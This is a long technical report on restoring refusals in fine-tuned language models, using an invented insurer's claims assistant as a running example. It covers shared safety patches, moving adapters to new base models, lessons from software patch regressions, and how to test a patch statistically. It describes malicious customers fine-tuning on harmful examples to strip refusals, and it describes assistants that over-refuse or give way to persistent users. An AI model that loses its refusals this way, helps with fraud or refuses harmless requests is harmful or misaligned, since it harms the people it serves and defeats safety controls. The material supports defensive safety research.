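Larkfield needs a stopgap for its false-invoice problem. On the day it learns of the flaw in August, it can add an instruction and start checking answers for repair invoices. Some honest policyholders will then have trouble getting help with genuine invoices, which the company might tolerate for a few weeks but not indefinitely. Once engineers repair the weights and test the result, they can relax or remove the check.

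The goodwill payments are harder to fix from outside the model, because a safety classifier has nothing to flag. Larkfield could cap the payments in its own software, which would limit the loss immediately, but the assistant would still concede too readily below the cap. A lasting fix would have to change how the assistant negotiates, most likely by training it on better examples.

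## Using one patch for many customized models

A company such as Google or AWS that fine-tunes and hosts models for its customers may have hundreds of models to repair. Choosing a method and a repair strength for each one would take far more work than repairing Larkfield's single claims assistant. A provider would like to make one safety patch and add it to every model built on the same base. Experiments suggest that this can restore refusals, at least in models of moderate size. But the patch has to suit models that fine-tuning has damaged to very different degrees, and it may not work after the base model changes.

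### Why one repair strength doesn't suit every model

Suppose fine-tuning has moved one customer's model 0.2 units in an unsafe direction and another's 1.0 unit. If a safety vector at full strength moves a model back 1.0 unit, it repairs the second model but pushes the first 0.8 units too far, so the first may start refusing harmless requests or get worse at its task. At a strength of 0.2, the vector repairs the first model but leaves most of the damage in the second.

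In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) measured this problem with RESTA, which adds a safety vector to the weights. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on 500 harmful examples, as a malicious customer might, and another on harmless dialogue summaries, as an honest customer might. They then patched both copies at the same strength and gradually raised it. The share of safe answers from the malicious customer's model rose from 10.5% to 74.4%, but the honest customer's summary score fell from 50.4% to 6.3%. The patch therefore ruined the honest customer's model while still leaving about a quarter of the other model's answers unsafe.

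Public models also vary widely in safety. *Safety Direction Adapter* compared seven public derivatives of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with the original on several lists of harmful requests. One derivative scored 14.2 points lower for safety than the original, and another scored 6.2 points higher. A provider that sets the patch's strength for the average model would make it too weak for the first and might make the second refuse too much.

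### Training a patch on a series of damaged models

Li and colleagues tried to improve the patch itself rather than adjust its strength. Their method, TRACE, produces a LoRA adapter that is meant to restore refusals, whether the damage is slight or severe, without changing the model's other answers. The provider can't see future customers' data, so it imitates their training using its own data. For this, Li and colleagues used 5,000 harmful examples and 5,000 ordinary instructions, both from public collections. In the steps below, θ stands for the model's weights, φ for the patch, *L* for the usual fine-tuning loss, and η and η′ for the sizes of the training steps.

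1. **Damage the model a little.** With the patch switched off, the provider updates all the model's weights on a batch of harmful requests with compliant answers and a batch of ordinary instructions:

   θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η∇*L*(θₜ₋₁; harmful answers, ordinary answers).

2. **Improve the patch.** The provider freezes the damaged weights, switches the patch on and updates only the patch. This time the harmful requests come with refusals:

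   φₜ = φₜ₋₁ − η′∇*L*(θₜ + φₜ₋₁; refusals, ordinary answers).

3. **Repeat.** The provider alternates between these two steps, going through the data ten times. The damage accumulates, so the patch has to work on a slightly worse model each time.

4. **Reuse the patch.** The provider adds the finished patch at full strength to every customized model with the same base. It doesn't adjust anything for individual customers or look at their data.

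The patch had to be trained on the whole series of damaged models to work. In one comparison, 9.6% of an unpatched model's answers were safe. This changed to 16.0% with a patch trained only on the undamaged base model, 9.0% with one trained only on the most damaged version, and 100% with the full method.

The ordinary instructions were just as important. Leaving them out of either the damaging or the repairing step produced a patch that made the model repeat the same few tokens and lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, from 68.3% to 24.7%, about what guessing would give.

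Li and colleagues conjecture that the patch works because it outweighs harmful changes of any size while hardly interfering with the task. If so, its strength would not need to match the damage, since applying more patch than a model needs would do little harm. Another of their experiments supports this explanation. When they replaced RESTA's safety vector with TRACE's patch and again varied the strength, the best combined result was 97.8% safe answers with a summary score of 46.3%.

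### How well the shared patch worked

Li and colleagues tested the patch on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Some simulated customers fine-tuned their models only on harmful examples, while others mixed 500 harmful examples into the training data for an ordinary task. All of them updated every weight in the model. The table shows the percentage of answers to harmful requests that an automatic classifier judged safe. "One example" is Zhang and colleagues' method of retraining on a single refusal.

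| Model and customer's data | No patch | One example | RESTA | Safe Delta | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 100 harmful examples | 18 | 100 | 99 | 18 | 100 |
| Llama, 500 harmful examples | 10 | 67 | 15 | 12 | 100 |
| Llama, 1,000 harmful examples | 11 | 13 | 8 | 15 | 100 |
| Qwen, 100 harmful examples | 3 | 36 | 10 | 44 | 100 |
| Qwen, 500 harmful examples | 5 | 53 | 3 | 15 | 100 |
| Qwen, 1,000 harmful examples | 2 | 2 | 3 | 21 | 100 |
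| Llama, summaries and harmful examples | 11 | 47 | 13 | 98 | 100 |
| Llama, database queries and harmful examples | 20 | 35 | 21 | 98 | 98 |
| Llama, arithmetic and harmful examples | 12 | 33 | 21 | 98 | 100 |
| Qwen, summaries and harmful examples | 2 | 24 | 30 | 100 | 98 |
| Qwen, database queries and harmful examples | 4 | 7 | 4 | 100 | 94 |
| Qwen, arithmetic and harmful examples | 1 | 40 | 50 | 100 | 100 |

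With TRACE, at least 94% of answers were safe in every case, and no task score changed by more than 1.7 points. Safe Delta did slightly better on two of the Qwen models, but it cut the arithmetic score of one Llama model from 40% to 2%. When Li and colleagues let the malicious customers train for up to 30 passes through their data instead of 5, at least 98.7% of answers were safe with TRACE.

The one-example repair did much worse than its inventors' tests would suggest. It worked perfectly on Llama after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, as Zhang and colleagues also found. With larger sets it often failed, and it cut a harmlessly tuned Llama model's score on database queries from 81% to 19%. Aliev and colleagues also saw it badly reduce task scores. Because two independent teams have had trouble with the method, a provider shouldn't apply it to hundreds of models without checking each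 one.

Scores from a second judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, confirmed that models patched with TRACE refuse nearly all requests (94% to 100%). But Luna's scores showed less damage from the harmful training than the classifier's did. According to Luna, an unpatched model trained on the 500 harmful examples refused 58% of requests, while the classifier had rated at most 10% of such a model's answers safe.

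Every safety figure in these results comes from a model trained partly or wholly on harmful examples, which is the main gap for an honest customer. Li and colleagues give task scores for customers who used only harmless data, but not how safe those models were before or after the patch. Larkfield also used only harmless data. Its model is less damaged than those trained on harmful examples, so the patch would probably repair it, but someone would have to measure the result.

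The experiments also cover only two models, of 8 or 9 billion weights, and only plainly harmful requests. Li and colleagues leave ambiguous requests and over-refusal to future work. This matters because they trained the patch on a single stock refusal, repeated for every harmful request. The patch lowered the MMLU score by 0.3 points, but MMLU doesn't measure over-refusal.

### Shared patches with adjustments for each model

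*Safety Direction Adapter* tested a shared patch on models that other people had fine-tuned and published. The patch is a very small adapter built without training from a single direction in the base model's internal activity, which is calculated from the model's responses to different kinds of prompts. In the Llama group, fine-tuning had lowered safety by an average of 4.9 points, and the patch raised it by 8.5. The 4.9 overstates the typical loss because the group included the raw Llama model, which never had the later safety training. Without that model, the average loss was 3.1 points.

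The patch suited the Qwen group less well. Fine-tuning had not lowered those models' safety on average and had mainly made them refuse more harmless requests. The patch still made them safer than their base model, but safety gains more often came with extra refusals of harmless requests or a loss of general ability.

*SafeGene* (Wang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) combines a shared patch with a small adjustment for each model. The provider does the computationally heavy part once for each base model. It slightly weakens the safety of a copy of the base model, then trains an adapter to restore the original behavior. It keeps the adapter only in the layers that react more strongly to harmful text than to harmless text.

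For each customized model, the provider then learns one number per layer, α, which sets how strongly the patch acts there. Every α starts at 1, and a few examples from the customer's field are enough to adjust it. The training penalizes (α − 1)², which keeps each α near 1, and the size of α, which weakens the patch where it isn't needed.

Wang and colleagues tested five models on four tasks. Fine-tuning had raised harmful compliance by 7.7 points on average, and the adjusted patch lowered it by 11.5. The drop ranged from 17.5 to 26.0 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only from 2.8 to 7.7 for Llama-3-8B. Many of the patched models were still far from safe. Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on news articles and then patched, carried out 38% of the harmful requests on one list, compared with 41% for its base model. The method can return a model to its base model's level, but this helps little if the base model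 itself does badly on the test.

Computing time is a weak reason to prefer a shared patch. On Li and colleagues' hardware, TRACE took about 21 minutes to prepare and 0.4 seconds to apply to each model, not counting loading and saving. On that hardware, patching 300 models would take about 23 minutes with TRACE, 36 with RESTA and 75 with the one-example repair. TRACE saves more by avoiding the search for a patch strength, because the provider must run another full set of tests for every strength it tries on a model. With TRACE, the provider has to test each patched model only once. It could make the shared patch its default and individually repair only the models that fail.

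### What ties a patch to one base model

An adapter fits only matrices of the right size. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes what changed between Qwen3-1.7B and its successor, Qwen3.5-2B. The number of layers fell from 28 to 24, and three-quarters of the new model's layers use a different mechanism with different matrices. The vocabulary grew from about 152,000 tokens to 248,000. As a result, much of an adapter for the old model has no matching matrices in the new one.

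Even when the sizes match, the adapter may no longer work. A layer with an adapter receives a list of numbers *x* from the layer below and computes *Wx* + *BAx*. Training fitted *B* and *A* to the old *W* and to the values of *x* that the old model produced. A new version changes *W*, and its changes to earlier layers also change *x*.

Chen and colleagues measured the effect with Qwen3-4B, whose developer had released a retrained version with the same structure. They trained adapters on the original version to tag films the way each of 19 users would. The adapters loaded into the new version without trouble, but accuracy fell by 7.2 points on average and declined for 18 of the 19 users. The new combination mistagged 23% of the films that the old one had tagged correctly. If a safety adapter behaved the same way, it would still appear to be installed, but the model would have lost many of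 its refusals.

Mismatches of this kind are common on public sites. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) checked a random sample of 80 public LoRA adapters to see whether each belonged to the exact base model it was listed for and whether it changed the weights by more than a trivial amount. Only six passed. One adapter listed for Llama 3.1 had been trained on Llama 3. The model's arithmetic score fell by 21.7 points when a combination of several adapters included this one, and by 9.2 points when it was left out. Another adapter was so small that it had no effect.

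A provider can run both checks in seconds before it installs a patch. For the second check, it multiplies out *BA* in every layer, squares the resulting numbers, adds them up and takes the square root. In the audit, the result was 0.02 for the useless adapter and between 1.1 and 16.6 for the four sound ones. The checks do not detect an adapter that is merely weak, or one that somebody has deliberately made harmful.

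Adapters tied to one base model can require a lot of upkeep, as Apple's do. Each version of Apple's adapter-training toolkit works with only certain operating-system versions, so an app developer may need several adapters to reach all of their users. In a thread on Apple's developer forum, *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a developer asked for the OS 27 version and learned that Apple does not support adapters from that release onward.

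In one experiment, a safety patch made from one model also worked on another. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) extracted a safety direction from each of two Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion weights, and applied each direction to the other model. Both became safer, and the smaller one gained more from the larger model's direction than from its own. The swap was possible only because the two models represent their internal activity as lists of numbers of the same length. They also belong to the same generation from the same developer, so the result is weak evidence that a patch would work on a new generation.

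### Carrying fine-tuning over to a newer base model

When a provider changes its base model, it can train a new shared patch fairly cheaply. The customers' own fine-tuning is harder to replace, especially if they have deleted their data. *ReLoRA* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that retraining 2,000 adapters after each base update, at four hours each, would take 8,000 GPU-hours. Several teams have therefore tried to move the old fine-tuning to the new model.

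The simplest approach assumes that fine-tuning would change both versions in roughly the same way:

new customized model ≈ new base + (old customized model − old base).

Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) tried this on Llama 3.0 and 3.1 in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*. They took all the changes from Meta's instruction and safety training of version 3.0 and added them to the raw version 3.1. The table compares the result with the version 3.1 that Meta trained itself. All scores are percentages.

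| Test | Raw Llama 3.1 8B | With the change from 3.0 | Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 36.4 | 83.3 | 80.5 |
| Graduate-level science | 21.9 | 32.6 | 31.3 |
| School arithmetic | 56.6 | 79.8 | 86.5 |
| Competition mathematics | 19.3 | 29.9 | 50.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 66.8 | 65.1 | 72.9 |

The ability to follow instructions carried over completely, but mathematical ability carried over only in part, presumably because Meta had improved its mathematical training for version 3.1 and the older change couldn't include that improvement. The transfer also worked for Turkish, a more typical case of customization. Fine-tuning had raised Llama 3.0's score on a Turkish knowledge test to 43.2%, and the transferred change raised Llama 3.1's score from 27.7% to the same level. For Sinhala, however, Llama 3.1 already scored higher than the fine-tuned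 Llama 3.0, and the transfer lowered its score slightly.

The approach can fail badly when the two versions are far apart. Lin and colleagues also tested it on five snapshots of OLMo 2, an open model, saved at different points in its original training. The last snapshot solved 65.5% of the arithmetic problems. Its score rose to 77.1% when they added the fine-tuning change from the previous snapshot, compared with 75.5% when they fine-tuned it directly. Adding the change from the earliest snapshot instead lowered the score to 19.6%. Further fine-tuning after that failed transfer raised it to 78.6%, so a poor transfer can still be a good starting point for a customer that has kept its data.

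Xu and colleagues also start from the old adapter, but adjust it before retraining. In their first tests, an old adapter did worse on each of four updated versions of Llama-3.1-8B than on the original, though always better than no adapter. So they build the starting point by adding the base model's own update, multiplied by α, to the old adapter, multiplied by β, and search for the best values using 512 of the customer's examples. Changing α from 1 to 0.6 and β from 1 to 1.9 raised one model's accuracy at sorting newsgroup posts by topic from 35.6% to 77.2%. The best values differed between tasks, so one setting wouldn't suit every customer with this method either.

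Starting this way reduced the total time for six tasks from about 210 hours to 91, including the search, and the finished adapters were about a point more accurate than ones trained from scratch. But Xu and colleagues had updated the base model only by training rank-64 adapters. A developer's new generation of a model would normally differ much more from the previous one.

Some researchers want to avoid retraining. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) proposes a way to convert an adapter for a different family of models without the customer's data. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) looks for a change to the new model that affects its internal activity in the same way the old change affected the old model's. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) uses a few examples to estimate which parts of the old change would also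 help the new model, and keeps only those. It notes that a large gap has remained between transferred fine-tuning and fine-tuning the new model directly.

Copying the old model's behaviour may be more reliable than copying its weights. Chen and colleagues run the old customized model on stored inputs, then train a new adapter on the new base to reproduce its outputs. The two models can have different layers and vocabularies because only the outputs pass between them. Across three changes of base-model generation, the film-tagging adapters stayed about as accurate as before, and within 1.7 points of adapters retrained on the users' own tags.

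Larkfield could do this when its base model retires, even if it had deleted what its claims staff wrote and kept only the policyholders' messages. The old assistant would write the replies, but these would reproduce its faults, including overly generous goodwill payments, so the company would have to correct the replies first.

These transfer experiments measured skill at tasks, not refusals. Fine-tuning that transfers well might also transfer its damage to safety, so Larkfield would need to retest its assistant's safety whichever method it chose.

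### Compatibility in software and in models

Software engineers have a similar problem with libraries, which are packages of code that other programs use. Many publishers follow a convention called semantic versioning, in which changing the first part of a version number signals that the update may break programs that depend on the library. An earlier study had found that breaking changes were widespread regardless of the version number and significantly affected other programs. *Breaking Bad?* (2021) examined Maven Central, the main public collection of Java libraries, and found that publishers had become significantly better at following the convention. Version numbers are a useful warning, but engineers still have to test an update before they rely on it.

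Mismatches are much harder to spot from model names. The retrained Qwen3-4B that spoiled so many film tags had the same name as its predecessor except for a suffix. Aharon and colleagues found that two of the four adapters they had collected for version 0.3 of a Mistral model belonged to version 0.1 or 0.2.

Security fixes often fit older copies of a program. In *Applicable Micropatches and Where to Find Them*, Malone, Wang and colleagues (2021) collected 406 fixes for publicly known vulnerabilities and used Git, a program that records changes to code, to try applying each one to earlier versions of the same software. About two-thirds of the fixes, 279, applied to at least one older version, and those reached back 1.6 years on average. These figures are upper limits on how many fixes would work and how far back, because they did not check whether the patched programs would compile or run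 correctly.

Many of the 127 failures had little to do with the fix itself. All 13 fixes for the database program SQLite failed because every change to SQLite also updates a file that lists its contents, and Git reported a conflict in that file. Others failed because the publisher had split the fix into several parts or combined it with unrelated changes. Security fixes are much easier to reuse when publishers keep them small and separate.

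Fixes become harder to reuse as copies of a program diverge. *An Investigation of Patch Porting Practices of the Linux Kernel Ecosystem* (2024) found that maintainers generally transfer fewer fixes to older versions of Linux, because fewer fixes still apply to them. The number also depends on how much effort maintainers put in. SUSE's edition, based on kernel 4.12, received 35.1 fixes a day, while Oracle's received 15.9 despite using the newer kernel 4.14. According to *Program Repair* (2022), developers transferred 8% of the Linux kernel's patches from 2011 to 2019 to an older version, and half of those transfers took more than 46 days.

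In the OLMo results, too, fine-tuning transferred well between neighbouring snapshots but badly between distant ones. But a customer's own changes interfere less with a patch to a model than with a patch to a program. If a customer has rewritten the lines that a software fix changes, Git usually can't apply the fix. In the TRACE experiments, the shared patch still worked even though the simulated customers had changed every weight in their models.

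Models are also riskier to update than software libraries because an incompatible patch can install without an error. A library has a declared interface, which lists the functions it offers and what each one accepts and returns. If an update removes a function, a program that needs it may fail to compile, and the error message names the missing function. Git likewise reports which file caused a conflict. A model's interface specifies only that text goes in and text comes out, not that the model should refuse to draft a false invoice. A computer can add any two sets of weights of the same size, so a provider that installs an old patch on a new base model will discover a failure only by testing the model's answers.

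## Testing a patch for regressions

A safety patch can leave part of the original fault in place or break something that used to work. Software researchers have measured how often fixes do either, but nobody appears to have compiled comparable figures for language model patches, so the software studies are the best available guide to how much testing a patch needs.

### How often software fixes go wrong

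For *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Yin, Yuan and colleagues sampled fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes were incorrect and had affected users. Concurrency bugs, in which parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other, were the hardest to fix, and 39% of the fixes for them were incorrect. Developers who had never touched the relevant files wrote 27% of the incorrect fixes. Engineers who patch a model are always in a similar position, because nobody can read a model's weights as they would read code.

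Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, studied over 4,000 fixes for 3,094 publicly known vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects. They searched each project's history for later changes that named the same vulnerability or the earlier fix. After setting aside cases where all the changes arrived within a day, they had 440 vulnerabilities with follow-up changes, or 14.2% of the total. They read a random sample of 50. In 26 of them the first fix had left the hole partly open, and in 17 it had introduced a new error. Scaled up, that gives

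14.2% × 26/50 ≈ 7% incomplete, and 14.2% × 17/50 ≈ 5% harmful.

With a sample of 50, the 7% could easily be 5% or 9%. Both figures are also minimums, because the search missed any follow-up that didn't mention the original fix. That probably explains part of the gap between the two studies. The studies also differ in scope. Yin and colleagues covered bugs of all kinds in large operating systems, while Li and Paxson covered only security fixes, which tend to be small. The median security fix changed 7 lines of code, compared with 16 for other fixes. Li and Paxson don't conclude that security fixes are any safer than others.

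Two newer studies used larger collections. Woo, Choi and Lee (2025), in *A large-scale analysis of the effectiveness of publicly reported security patches*, automatically searched for supplementary patches to 8,100 security patches. Qi, Li and Wang (2026), in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, started from 25,113 vulnerabilities and read all 1,646 cases where the US government's vulnerability database listed more than one patch.

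| Study | What counted as a faulty fix | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Incorrect, with an effect on users | 14.8% to 24.4% |
| Li and Paxson | Left the hole partly open | about 7% |
| Li and Paxson | Introduced a new error | about 5% |
| Woo and colleagues | Needed a supplementary patch | 5.9% |
| Qi, Li and Wang | Incomplete, with the later patch listed in the database | 2.6% |
| Qi, Li and Wang | Introduced a bug, with the later patch listed in the database | 0.5% |

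The last two figures are low mainly because the database is incomplete. Woo and colleagues found that public reports omitted the need for a supplementary patch in 84.6% of the cases they detected. A company that installs only the published fix may therefore still be vulnerable.

Some of these failures resemble failures of safety patches. The makers of Electron, a tool for building desktop applications, tried to block malicious links with a list of forbidden terms, but attackers could still get through because the check mishandled upper and lower case. A model trained on a few refusals could likewise refuse the wording it has seen and comply with a paraphrase. Qi, Li and Wang describe a Linux patch that was meant to reject illegal device names but also rejected most of the legal ones, much as an over-refusing model rejects harmless requests.

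*Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traced 26 faulty security fixes in the Linux kernel to three common causes. Developers had treated the symptom of a crash rather than its cause, overlooked similar code elsewhere, or made a new mistake while writing the fix. Most of the faults took between 50 and 200 days to discover.

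In Li and Paxson's sample, the median follow-up fix came about six months after an incomplete fix and about one month after one that broke something. Users complain when a program stops working, but a remaining vulnerability doesn't inconvenience them until somebody exploits it. The same is probably true of models. If a patch makes the claims assistant at Larkfield, the invented insurer, refuse to discuss burglary, policyholders will complain within days. If the patched assistant still helps with fraud, nobody will complain, so the company has to test for that itself.

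### Accuracy can hide what broke

When a patch changes a program's code, engineers usually rerun a fixed set of tests and investigate every new failure. Companies often judge a model by its average score instead, which can conceal a lot of change. Suppose Larkfield asks its assistant the same 1,000 claims questions before and after a patch:

| | Correct after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
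| Correct before | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Wrong before | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Suppose a model's accuracy on 1,000 test items is 90% both before and after a patch, but 30 correct answers have become wrong and 30 wrong ones have become correct. The 30 answers that became wrong are negative flips. Some papers divide them by all the items, which gives 3%, and others by the items that were correct before, which gives 3.3%. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, an October 2026 paper on revising prompts, also measures churn, the amount of change in both directions.

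Refusals can be counted the same way. If a patch reduces harmful compliance from 60 requests in 400 to 20, the model may now refuse 48 requests it used to comply with and comply with 8 it used to refuse. Those 8 could share a topic that the patch's training examples didn't cover. *CASPER* (2026) tests groups of related items, because results on single items are too unstable to judge a model by and an overall average is too coarse. Larkfield could group its questions by type of claim.

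Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured negative flips between successive versions of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The table shows some of the results, with flips as a share of the questions the old model had answered correctly.

| Update | Test | Change in accuracy | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | −0.6 points | 277 of 951 (29.1%) |
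| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | +14.2 points | 217 of 880 (24.7%) |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | School arithmetic | +12.7 points | 132 of 559 (23.6%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | Short programs | +2.8 points | 40 of 296 (13.5%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | School arithmetic | +3.1 points | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) |

The MMLU-Pro figures probably overstate the loss of knowledge. The old Llama answered only 951 of 3,000 questions correctly, and some of those answers must have been lucky guesses, which a new model would easily get wrong. The arithmetic results for Mistral are harder to dismiss, because the new model scored nearly 13 points higher but still failed almost a quarter of the problems the old one had solved.

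Chance also affects flips when a model picks its words with some randomness. To account for this, Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each of 900 questions 50 times. They counted an item as reliably worse only if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, average scores rose on all three tests, yet 5.0% of the knowledge questions, 6.0% of the mathematics problems and 8.3% of the instruction-following tasks became reliably worse. Xu and Wu deliberately chose tests on which the models often got an item right only some of the time, so ordinary work might show fewer flips.

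They also checked what a company would have seen if it had asked each question only once. Of the 202 items that became reliably worse across all their comparisons, a single run showed 87 as negative flips, 105 as unchanged and 10 as improvements. The single runs showed 175 negative flips in all, so only about half of those flips were reliable regressions. Cacioli (2026) found a similar result for smaller open models in *Beyond the Mean*, where a single run missed 42% of the items that had really changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those that hadn't.

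All these figures describe new versions released by a developer, which change a model far more than a safety patch does. A patch should normally cause fewer flips, but a company can confirm this only by saving the answers to each test item from before and after the patch and comparing them.

### Methods that reduce negative flips

One way to reduce flips is to stop partway between the old model and the new one. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, retrained classifiers on new data and then mixed the two sets of weights:

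mixed weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × new weights.

This reduced negative flips while keeping the new model's higher accuracy. For a safety vector, averaging the patched and unpatched weights is the same as halving the repair strength. So Larkfield's February search for the best repair strength was also a way to limit flips, provided it counted them at each strength.

Other methods constrain the training itself. *MUSCLE* (2024) trains an adapter that keeps an updated model's behaviour closer to its predecessor's, and reports up to 40% fewer negative flips. *FlipGuard* (2024) limits regressions while a model learns from human preferences, a stage that often includes safety training.

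The method in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) is closer to a safety patch because it teaches a tuned model to decline some questions about images. The only change it can make to an answer is to withhold it. The engineer sets the threshold for declining by measuring how many previously correct answers would be lost on images kept out of training. A company could set a safety classifier's threshold the same way, using harmless requests that the model already handles well.

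Sheng and Lu tried sending the 10% of questions most likely to have regressed back to the old model. Accuracy clearly improved in only one of the three cases they report, by 1.8 points. Using the old model this way would also be a poor choice after a safety patch, because it carries out harmful requests.

### A test suite, in order

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of important cases, including every failure seen before, and rerunning it whenever the model, its instructions or its reference documents change. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, add that each category of risk needs its own score, so that a gain in one can't hide a loss in another. For a safety patch, it makes sense to start with the faults the patch is most likely to leave or cause, and finish with the slowest tests:

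1. Harmful requests show whether the repair is complete. The set should include adversarial wordings, other languages that customers use, and the company's own problems, such as Larkfield's false invoices. None of the requests should come from the data used to make the patch. An English test alone would have missed RESTA's weaker results in Vietnamese.
2. Harmless requests that look harmful detect over-refusal. The most useful ones closely resemble a harmful request. Larkfield might pair a request for help disguising arson with a question about whether a policy covers arson by a tenant.
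3. The customer's own task shows whether the patch has damaged what the fine-tuning was for. Real questions with agreed answers are best, in groups large enough to show that one type of claim has suffered.
4. Output format and tool calls matter when another program reads the answers. A tool call is a structured message that asks software to do something, such as open a claim. A person would understand a correct answer with a polite sentence in front of it, but the software might reject it.
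5. Long conversations reveal faults that build up over several messages, such as giving way to a persistent user or forgetting an earlier instruction.
6. A retest after further tuning shows whether the repair is likely to last. The engineer fine-tunes a copy of the patched model on a small batch of ordinary data and repeats the earlier tests.

Format failures are easy to underestimate. Chishti and colleagues gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models, three to five times each. Code for databases and logins stayed stable, but one model wrapped its output in extra data, another wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and several returned empty results on a structured-data task. The test was small and manual, so it shows that these failures can happen but not how often. Xu and Wu provide firmer evidence. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points under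 strict marking, but by only 0.04 points when the marking ignored superficial format differences. The change would have been a real regression for a company whose software needs the exact format, though customers who simply read the answers might not have noticed it.

The conversation test needs two parts, as Larkfield's goodwill payments illustrate. A patch that stops the assistant from giving way might also stop it from changing its mind when a policyholder produces a receipt. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) describes this danger and measures the two behaviours separately. In one test, the model starts with a correct answer and the user objects without evidence; in the other, it starts with a wrong answer and the user supplies evidence. A good patch should make the model keep its answer in the first test while still letting it correct its answer in the second.

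Experiments by Guo, Chen and colleagues suggest that the retest after tuning will often go badly. The company may still be able to use the patch now if that happens, but it will probably need another repair after the next round of tuning.

### How many prompts are enough

A patched model can pass every request in a test and still carry out some harmful requests later. If it carries out a share *p* of harmful requests, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a true rate of 1% and 300 requests, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Zero failures in 300 requests is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. This upper limit is approximately 3/*n*, so ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests without a failure.

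The calculation assumes that the test requests are a random sample of what users will send. Three hundred rewordings of ten requests provide much less information than 300 different requests. Attackers also break this assumption, because they keep trying requests until one works.

Comparing two versions takes more prompts. If each version gets its own set of requests, the number needed per version is approximately

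*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none.

| Harmful compliance rates to tell apart | Requests per version |
|---|---|
| 15% and 5% | 140 |
| 10% and 5% | 430 |
| 5% and 4% | 6,700 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 |

In Larkfield's test of 400 requests, February's patch cut the rate from 15% to 5%, a large enough drop to show that the patch had worked. A higher repair strength gave 4%, but showing that this was better than 5% would take far more requests.

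A company can often manage with fewer by giving both versions the same prompts and looking only at the ones whose result changed. This is paired testing. If *b* items broke and *c* improved, the standard test, named after the statistician Quinn McNemar, calculates

*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*),

and a value above about 2 is unlikely to be chance. Suppose a patch breaks 40 of Larkfield's 1,000 claims answers and improves 20, so accuracy falls from 90% to 88%. Then *z* is 20/√60, or 2.6, which is good evidence of a real decline. If the company had ignored the pairing and compared 90% with 88% as though they came from separate sets of questions, *z* would have been only 1.4, and it might have dismissed the drop as noise.

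How much pairing reduces the number of requests needed depends on how many results flip in each direction. Suppose a change raises harmful compliance from 1% to 2% because the model starts complying with 1.2% of the requests and stops complying with 0.2%. A paired test then needs about 1,100 requests instead of 2,300. If the two versions fail independently, pairing doesn't reduce the number.

Running one request fifty times shows how often the model carries out that request, but little about how it handles others. To estimate an overall rate, Larkfield should use its available test runs on different requests, running each once. For the few requests where a single failure would be serious, such as revealing another policyholder's address, it should run each many times on both versions.

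### Mistakes by automatic judges

With thousands of answers to grade, most companies will use another model as the judge, and its grading errors can be larger than the difference they want to measure. In the TRACE experiments, for example, the two judge models produced very different estimates of how much damage the harmful training had done.

Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful answers but also flags 2% of safe ones. If the true harmful compliance rate is 1%, the judge will report

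0.90 × 1% + 0.02 × 99% ≈ 2.9%.

Most of its alarms are false, because safe answers are so much more common. A model with a true rate of 2% would score about 3.8%. The gap between the two models has narrowed slightly, and the false alarms add noise, so the company would need more prompts than the table suggests. If it knows the judge's error rates, it can correct the result:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate).

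Here that gives (2.9% − 2%) / (90% − 2%), which is again about 1%.

People can measure the judge's false-alarm rate by reading every answer it flags. In a test of 2,300 requests, that would be about 66 answers, of which about 21 would be harmful. Harmful answers that the judge misses are harder to find, because there would be only two or three among the more than 2,200 it passed. Testers can estimate the miss rate more efficiently by giving the judge a separate set of answers that people have already found harmful, for instance from the unpatched model, and counting how many it catches.

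The company should check the judge on answers from both versions, since a patch can change a model's style as well as its behaviour. A change in style can mislead the judge, as the curly apostrophes that inflated Paramkusham's result did. If the judge makes the same errors on both versions, they largely cancel out in the comparison. If it makes more errors on the patched version, the comparison can show a false regression or hide a real one.

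### Acceptance rules fixed in advance

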